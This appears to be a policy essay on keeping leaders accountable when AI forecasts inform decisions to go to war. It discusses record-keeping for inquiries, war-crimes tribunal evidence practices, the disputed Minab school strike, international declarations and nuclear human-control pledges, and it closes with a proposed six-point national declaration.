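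Straw made the main argument against recording so much in 2009, when the cabinet vetoed the release of minutes from one of its meetings. He wrote that ministers must be able to disagree without fearing that they will later have to answer personally for their views. A minister who expects publication may say less, or say it outside the meeting. But Straw was defending the secrecy of minutes, and a government can keep a full record while closing it for years to everyone except a court or an inquiry. Those who argued against a war that turned out to be a mistake have the most reason to want their words on file.

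Somebody outside the chain of command should hold the record, since the intelligence service and the supplier could both have reasons to get rid of it. Whoever holds it would also need a working copy of the model, because a company may withdraw an old version long before an inquiry begins. The Iraq Inquiry had to negotiate over secrecy only with governments, but an inquiry into an AI forecast might also have to negotiate with a company over trade secrets, unless the contract had already settled this.

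### Logan's case for judging without full transparency

Sarah Logan thinks the search for explainable AI puts too much weight on documents. Officials in a democracy write minutes and memos, and citizens have come to believe they can hold a government to account only if they can see how it reached a decision. In a talk announced in *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (ANU Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs, 2026), she argued that accountability requires neither certainty nor such records. International criminal courts decide who was responsible even though they never have a complete view of the past or of a defendant's mind.

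Logan's example is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court that operated from 1993 to 2017. The tribunal seldom had papers like the captured Nazi state archives that prosecutors used at Nuremberg, and it relied partly on new technologies that its judges could not have explained. She draws three practices from its cases.

The first is corroboration. Radislav Krstić was a Bosnian Serb general tried for the massacre of thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Survivors described the executions. Investigators found shell casings and traces of explosives and human tissue at some of the sites, experts examined the mass graves, and aerial photographs showed where the ground had changed. The judges relied on how well these sources agreed, rather than on any one method.

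Contestability means that the other side can challenge the evidence. In the trial of Vujadin Popović and others, the defence called its own experts to dispute the DNA matching that had identified victims and the qualifications of the people who did it. The judges heard both sides and found that the challenge "serves only to strengthen" their confidence in the results.

Authentication is a decision to trust material because of where it came from. The United States supplied images of disturbed earth that suggested mass graves, on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had obtained them. Lawyers for Zdravko Tolimir, another Bosnian Serb general, objected that they could not test the images. The tribunal admitted them and treated them much like certified documents. By contrast, a special tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit documents from WikiLeaks because it could not verify them.

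Logan recommends that governments check a model's output against several other sources, let competing systems and experts challenge it, and record where the training data came from. This is good advice, and her main claim is right about leaders. To decide whether the head of government in the invented case was careless, an inquiry needs to know what the leader read, asked and ignored, which it can establish without understanding the model. Deciding whether the supplier was at fault would take more technical evidence, but even then, repeated tests may be enough.

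The comparison with the tribunal is weaker in other ways. Laboratories can test a DNA method on thousands of samples whose origin they know, so judges can learn how often it fails, but nobody has thousands of known cases in which one state was about to attack another to test a model on. The graves, the survivors and the photographs were also separate sources of evidence about a past event, unlike the analysts and the model in the invented case.

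The American images are a poor precedent for AI because the United States was giving the tribunal evidence about somebody else and was not itself on trial. A government whose own war is under investigation would be asking others to trust a secret tool that it had chosen and used to justify its actions. Logan recognises part of this problem when she warns that private companies could limit debate about their systems, as the United States did with its images.

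Incomplete evidence can also lead to acquittals. The trial judges convicted Krstić of genocide, but in 2004 the appeal judges decided that the evidence did not prove he had shared the intent to destroy the group. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead, and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35. The physical evidence proved what had happened much better than it proved what Krstić had intended. Gaps in the evidence would protect a leader accused of aggression in the same way.

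An inquiry that cannot imprison anyone could be less generous than a criminal court and presume that a missing log would have been unfavourable to the government that failed to keep it. Deeks would similarly make a state prove that it had acted reasonably. Without a rule like this, a government could benefit from Logan's approach by keeping poor records and then asking to be judged on the ones that remain.

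### Whether reliance on AI makes states worse at learning

Inquiries also exist to prevent the next mistake. Erskine and Davis call this institutional learning. A state reflects on what it did, then changes its rules and structures so that the lesson survives when the people involved have left. They use Britain's response to the Iraq Inquiry as an example, though not a perfect one. A state that cannot learn, they argue, cannot take in the norms of restraint or respond properly when other countries condemn it. They expect reliance on AI to weaken this ability in four steps:

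1. AI tools reroute information, so established chains of command, and the reviews that go with them, break down at least for a while.
2. Nobody can fully explain a model's output, so the state cannot tell which part of its decision went wrong.
3. Deference to computers becomes official procedure, for instance when a government shortens the time for checking a forecast.
4. Models learn from the past, so a state that depends on them finds it harder to recognise new circumstances or act differently.

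Erskine and Davis call the result "institutional atrophy". They offer the idea as a framework for future research and do not measure how well any state learned before and after it adopted AI. Some steps in their argument have more support than others.

A state can learn from a mistake involving an AI model even though there is good technical evidence that models are hard to explain. Investigators can test a stored model, and a government can learn that it should have telephoned its neighbour without discovering why the model's forecast was wrong.

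The aircraft experiments give some evidence that individuals defer to computers, and Erskine and Davis cite older studies that found automation bias in teams. None of these studies shows that a whole government has built the bias into its rules. That would be fairly easy to test by comparing how much time official procedures allowed for checking intelligence before and after a new tool arrived.

The evidence that AI advice breaks chains of command is weak. Representatives of Rhombus Power have urged governments to reorganise processes designed around human inputs, but the company sells software and has a commercial interest in the change. Leaders can also bypass their own structures without AI. The ministerial committee that should have examined the case for invading Iraq last met to discuss Iraq in March 1999, four years before the war.

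The claim that AI ties a state to its past is the weakest of the four. It applies to a model that can only sort new events by their resemblance to old ones. A current language model can also describe situations that have never occurred, if asked. British analysts trusted Iraq's past behaviour too much in 2003, and a model told to argue that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction might have helped them. The risk remains if officials ask only for the most likely forecast, because the answer may repeat the assumptions in the reports they supply.

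Britain's experience also suggests that politics can limit learning more than a lack of information does. The government had an exceptionally full account of its failures but still refused the safeguard that MPs wanted most. The National Security Adviser admitted in 2017 that short-term deadlines could still drive the new council's work.

Armed forces routinely hold after-action reviews, in which the people involved compare what they expected with what happened. For a tool that forecasts attacks, the most useful reviews would follow crises that ended peacefully. If the tool had given a warning and no attack came, reviewers could ask who believed it, what stopped the leader from striking, and whether that safeguard would work again. They could do this within weeks, while memories were fresh and nobody faced prosecution for a war.

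### The school in Minab

An American strike during the war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Responsibility is disputed, and the important records are still secret. The case concerns targeting, which falls under *jus in bello*, rather than the decision to go to war. It is relevant here because officials and companies have already begun to explain what AI did or did not contribute.

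*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Press reports citing American officials attribute a strike on a school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

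Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

These statements could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still present an old database entry as a current target, and a human can approve that target without checking its date. An outdated map caused the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, so old information alone is not proof that AI was to blame. It is harder to determine whether Maven's speed left people too little time to notice that the entry was old. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once and may prepare targets long in advance, so we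 cannot tell from the average how long anyone spent on the school.

The record described above would settle much of this. The inputs would show how old the information was and who should have updated it. The list of readers and the objections would show who gave the warnings and who ignored them. Amodei's answer suggests that the supplier could not provide that record, so only the Pentagon can.

None of this is evidence that AI influenced the decision to start the war, and no published account shows that it did. But outsiders cannot rule out indirect influence through intelligence analysis. To find out, investigators would have to compare the assessments that the president and his advisers read before 28 February with the logs of any software that helped to write them.

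## Official statements that humans remain responsible

Investigators could judge a leader more easily if the government had stated before the war who would answer for decisions informed by AI. In a version of her recommendations sent to the United Nations, Erskine writes that this "needs to be stated explicitly".

Governments have endorsed three general declarations on military AI since 2023. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that autumn. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced the other two, the *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul (REAIM, 2024) and *Pathways to Action* in A Coruña, Spain (REAIM, 2026). The table compares all three with two UN resolutions and a pledge on nuclear weapons.

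| Text | Does it cover the decision to go to war? | Who is responsible? | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Only by implication | Senior officials and the military chain of command | No | States report on themselves |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Partly | "Humans" | No | Nobody |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Only by implication | States and individuals | No | States keep their own records |
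| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | Partly | Nobody in particular | No | Nobody, though states discuss the subject |
| French, British and American pledge, 2022 | For nuclear weapons only | The three governments promise human control | No | Nobody |

### The Political Declaration

Erskine and Miller argue that attempts to regulate military AI focus on the battlefield, and that negotiations have seldom covered limits on its use in deciding whether to fight. They suggest this is because forecasting software doesn't look like a weapon, civilians use the same models, and governments make these decisions in secret and dislike outside limits on their power to go to war.

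They count the Political Declaration as an example, because they read it as dealing only with weapons and the law on how to fight. Its text is broader. Military AI must comply with "applicable international law", which includes more than the law on fighting, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence applications, "including, but not limited to," weapons. Steene, who helped develop the declaration as a Pentagon adviser, and Jenks explain in a 2023 commentary that it covers software that helps defence leaders make decisions "from the battlefield to the boardroom". A defence minister's attack forecast would therefore fall within it.

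The declaration still leaves out the person who decides on war. States promise to make their military organisations adopt its principles, but a prime minister does not belong to a military organisation. Steene and Jenks point out that the paragraph on senior officials does not cover the use of a system. In the invented case, the declaration would have required a senior official to oversee the installation of the forecasting tool, but it does not address the leader who ordered a strike because of the tool's warning. It also says that people who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to resist automation bias. A head of government who reads a two-page summary of the output may not count as doing either.

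By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). The declaration is not legally binding. Each state promises to publish "appropriate information" about what it has done, and decides for itself what is appropriate.

### From Seoul to A Coruña

The Seoul Blueprint came closer to addressing the decision to go to war, and Erskine and Miller welcomed it for that reason. It lists a "lowering threshold of conflict" among the risks of military AI and names the UN Charter among the laws that apply. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states, including the United States, Britain and Australia.

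The Blueprint also contains the clearest rejection of misplaced responsibility in any of these texts. It states that humans remain responsible for their use of military AI and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". Erskine asks for this and for recognition that AI advice does not dilute a leader's responsibility. But a leader could accept every word of the Blueprint and still claim to share the blame with many engineers and analysts, because "humans" covers all of them equally.

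*Pathways to Action* is more precise, saying that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility for their omissions as well as their actions. Those omissions would include a leader's failure to ask how often an AI tool had been wrong. The document also says that AI should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that states should keep audit trails, set out clear chains of command and prepare for reviews after an operation.

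But the A Coruña text mentions neither the UN Charter nor nuclear weapons, and its list of risks no longer includes a lower threshold for conflict. The Charter binds every UN member regardless, so omitting it changes nobody's legal duties. Still, the newest of the three texts deals less with starting a war than the one before it. This supports the criticism that Erskine and Miller published a few days before the summit.

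Support has also fallen. Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 states in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Britain and Australia but not the United States or China. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the declaration left out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, and that it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

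### Discussions at the United Nations

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The draft referred to the risk of "lowering the threshold for conflict", and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

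The Secretary-General's report followed in June 2025. It was his first on AI in the military domain, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The report summarizes the recommendations that Erskine's project submitted, so governments could read there that leaders, executives and legislatures remain responsible when they rely on AI advice. But the report collects proposals from states and others, and including these recommendations doesn't show that any government agreed with them.

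In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on the report. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the discussion was mostly about conventional military operations, such as the use of the Maven system to find targets in Iran. Participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for judgement and could escalate a conflict by accident. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding, and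 the participants agreed on little beyond continuing the talks. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the talks as a possible start to a permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make one difficult to establish.

Escalation is closely related to going to war, since a government that misreads a border clash may start a war. But a state that keeps a war from escalating may still have had no good reason to start it. The A Coruña text and Klare's account of Geneva both suggest that the gap Erskine and Miller identified still existed in mid-2026.

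Automated self-defence has received more attention than AI advice because it involves weapons. The UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that the UN Charter applies to autonomous weapons. The discussion therefore at least covers an armed underwater vehicle that starts a war by mistake, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that persuades a leader to start one.

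### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been much more willing to promise that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States pledged to "maintain human control" over such decisions. In November 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle.

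A 2022 American policy document goes further, promising a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the intelligence a president receives. Later planning guidance repeats the promise, and the Seoul Blueprint uses almost the same wording.

Congress included a narrower principle in the annual defence law for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Unlike the pledges, this provision is part of a statute, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty. It concerns the execution of the order more than the advice behind it.

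In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States voted against, although they had made much the same promise in 2022. Their votes did not withdraw that promise. A government can accept human control and still object to other parts of a resolution, or to the Assembly making demands about its nuclear forces. But the votes suggest that these governments prefer to treat human control as their own policy, which they could change, rather than an obligation to other states.

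India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a conference in early December, 75 states that support a complete ban on nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under full human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries, including India, stayed away, according to a Telugu-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

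These promises were fairly easy to make because, as Erskine and Miller find, there is very little desire anywhere to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Governments do want AI advice, so a promise to limit its use would be harder to make.

The pledges also don't cover every use of AI that could influence a nuclear decision. In Erskine's project report, Benjamin Zala recommends assessing the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence and in powerful conventional weapons, such as precision missiles, that can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. He would include allies without nuclear weapons in that assessment. If such an ally used a model to detect a missile launch and passed on the warning, the model's output could influence a nuclear decision even though the ally had made no pledge.

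### What a human in the loop leaves open

A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens until a person acts. A human is "on the loop" if the system can act by itself but a person supervises it and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if the system works alone once somebody has switched it on.

The mistaken strike in the invented case would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, because the head of government ordered it. The promise requires a person to give the order but doesn't specify how much time that person needs, what they must read, or whether they may treat the forecast as a fact.

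Erskine and Miller ask whether a leader would understand the loop and be able to control it. They fear that the leader might only endorse outputs that he or she can neither understand nor check. They also doubt that there will be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly, and each may build its own AI tools. A president could then receive several conflicting forecasts during a crisis.

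Erskine and Miller treat disagreement between models as a further complication, but it could also help. A leader who sees that two models disagree has an immediate reason to doubt both, provided the models rely on different evidence. The disagreement is useless if someone combines the forecasts into one figure before the leader sees them.

The declarations only hint at how people should treat AI advice. The Political Declaration calls for "context-informed judgments". Under the A Coruña text, the right degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the risks, and how well trained and how tired the people involved are. Governments could test these general phrases. In Erskine's project report, Renic proposes that they use virtual reality exercises to find the points at which people can no longer exercise real control. Researchers would give decision-makers less and less time, or change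 what appears on the screen, and observe the effect on their decisions. If ministers in such an exercise could reject a false forecast with a day to think but not with an hour, the government would know roughly how much time they need to exercise the control it has promised.

### National policies

A single government can be more specific than 45 acting together because it can name particular posts. The American, British and Australian policies do this to different degrees.

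The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 make its personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. A separate directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, as Steene and Jenks describe. The Pentagon's more recent demand to use commercial models for any lawful purpose concerns what a model may do and does not establish who is responsible for acting on its advice.

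Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the Ministry of Defence to establish clearly which humans are responsible for an AI system and how they control it. Under a 2024 directive, each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Britain has also promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. The phrase is more informative than "human control" because it points to elected leaders.

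Australia's general policy on AI in government, introduced in 2024, exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. Defence scientists published a method in 2021 whose first step is to ask who is responsible for the AI, but it was guidance from researchers, not official policy. In Erskine's project report, Sarah Logan argues against excluding the whole national security sector from the government's work on AI safety. She also notes that the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the independent watchdog for Australia's intelligence agencies, found that many agencies were setting up boards to govern AI. The Inspector-General can enter an agency and read secret files, which makes the office a better check than anything in the international declarations.

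The British approach is the most useful of the three for tracing a faulty tool to a named person. But these are rules for departments that build, buy and use AI. The senior officer is responsible for the system, and the policies do not cover how a prime minister should treat its forecast. Rules on who must approve the use of force apply to the prime minister, but so far they do not mention AI.

### Supplementary responsibilities of restraint

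Erskine proposes adding to the norms of restraint. The existing norms govern when leaders may use force. Her "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" would govern whether, when and how leaders may use AI to judge whether those conditions are met. They would include looking for other explanations of a warning and not using a tool for a task it hasn't been tested on. These duties would fall on people and states, so nobody could fulfil them by improving the software.

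Her policy brief calls for somebody to draft these responsibilities but doesn't include a draft. A declaration by a single state might read as follows.

1. The head of government, the ministers who share in the decision and the legislators who approve it are responsible for any use of force, and so is the state. This includes force by an automated system that they have authorised. Advice from an AI system neither transfers nor reduces their responsibility.
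2. The government will not use an AI system to forecast attacks until it has measured the system's false alarms in past crises. It will not treat any system's output as a decision that force is lawful or justified.
3. The government will not use force first if its evidence of an imminent attack would be inadequate without an AI forecast, unless people working from separate sources have confirmed that forecast.
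4. Before relying on a forecast, the head of government will hear how likely it is to be wrong and the best case that no attack is coming, and will try to contact the other state.
5. The government will tell the legislature, and the Security Council in any report on self-defence, whether its case depended on an AI forecast.
6. An independent inspector will examine each year whether the government has kept these promises, and will publish as much of the result as secrecy allows.

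The third promise would be the hardest to obtain. A small state with few spies and no satellites might object that an AI forecast is the only warning it will get. It could still take precautions, and defend itself once an attack began. It would give up only the option of striking first based only on an AI forecast, which many states already consider unlawful. A larger state might accept the promise and then look for any weak second source that agreed with the forecast. The inspector would need to check whether that source was independent of the forecast.

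The second promise would prevent a minister from presenting a language model's conclusion as legal clearance, but a government lawyer could still use the model to find precedents or to argue against a draft opinion.

The text does not use the phrase "human in the loop" because the fourth promise specifies what that human must do. A government could adopt all six promises without revealing how its tools work.

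### Whether a declaration would change anything

A declaration like this would be easy to abandon. The United States led the Political Declaration in 2023 and supported the Seoul Blueprint in 2024. By mid-2026 it had voted against the UN talks, stayed away from them and declined to endorse the A Coruña text. It broke no legal obligation by doing so and faced no penalty.

A treaty would be stronger, but governments are not close to one. Around 100 countries support rules on weapons that work with little or no human oversight, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A November conference ended with a promise of further talks within two years, after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). States that cannot agree on weapons are unlikely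 to accept binding limits on the advice their leaders receive. Binding rules can also fail, since the War Powers Resolution is law and did not end the war on Iran.

Public statements can nevertheless affect the law over time. Buchan's argument about accidental uses of force relies heavily on what governments have said about cyber operations, and lawyers still cite Daniel Webster's letters about the *Caroline* more than 180 years later. The standard of care for a mistaken act of self-defence is unsettled, so early statements could matter more than usual. Ashley Deeks therefore recommends in Erskine's project report that Australia and its closest intelligence allies take public positions on that standard. If several governments declared that an unconfirmed AI forecast can't justify a first strike, a court or a victim state could later cite those declarations against them.

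A declaration could also help people inside a government. A legal adviser under pressure to approve a strike by the evening could point to a public promise that the leader would first hear the case against the AI's forecast. This effect is only plausible, since nobody has shown that existing declarations have changed a decision on the use of force. It also depends on the declaration naming specific tasks, because an adviser can do little with a promise that AI use will be "responsible".

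A declaration could make matters worse. After a mistaken war, a leader could say that the government had signed every international text and kept a human in the loop throughout. That might reassure the public, although neither fact shows that anyone checked the AI's warning. Vague declarations carry more of this risk than specific ones, because governments can more easily claim to have kept them.

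One way to test whether a government means what it signed is to check, a year later, which of its procedures have changed. Deeks suggests that armed forces openly review AI errors, modeled on their reviews of civilian casualties. A government could also publish how many false warnings of attack it received and who caught them. It could act without waiting for the United States, China or Russia. Zala recommends unilateral steps for AI in nuclear command, including moratoriums, and any state could adopt the six promises by itself. Australia would be a natural candidate because it endorsed both the Seoul and A Coruña texts and funded the research behind Zala's recommendation.
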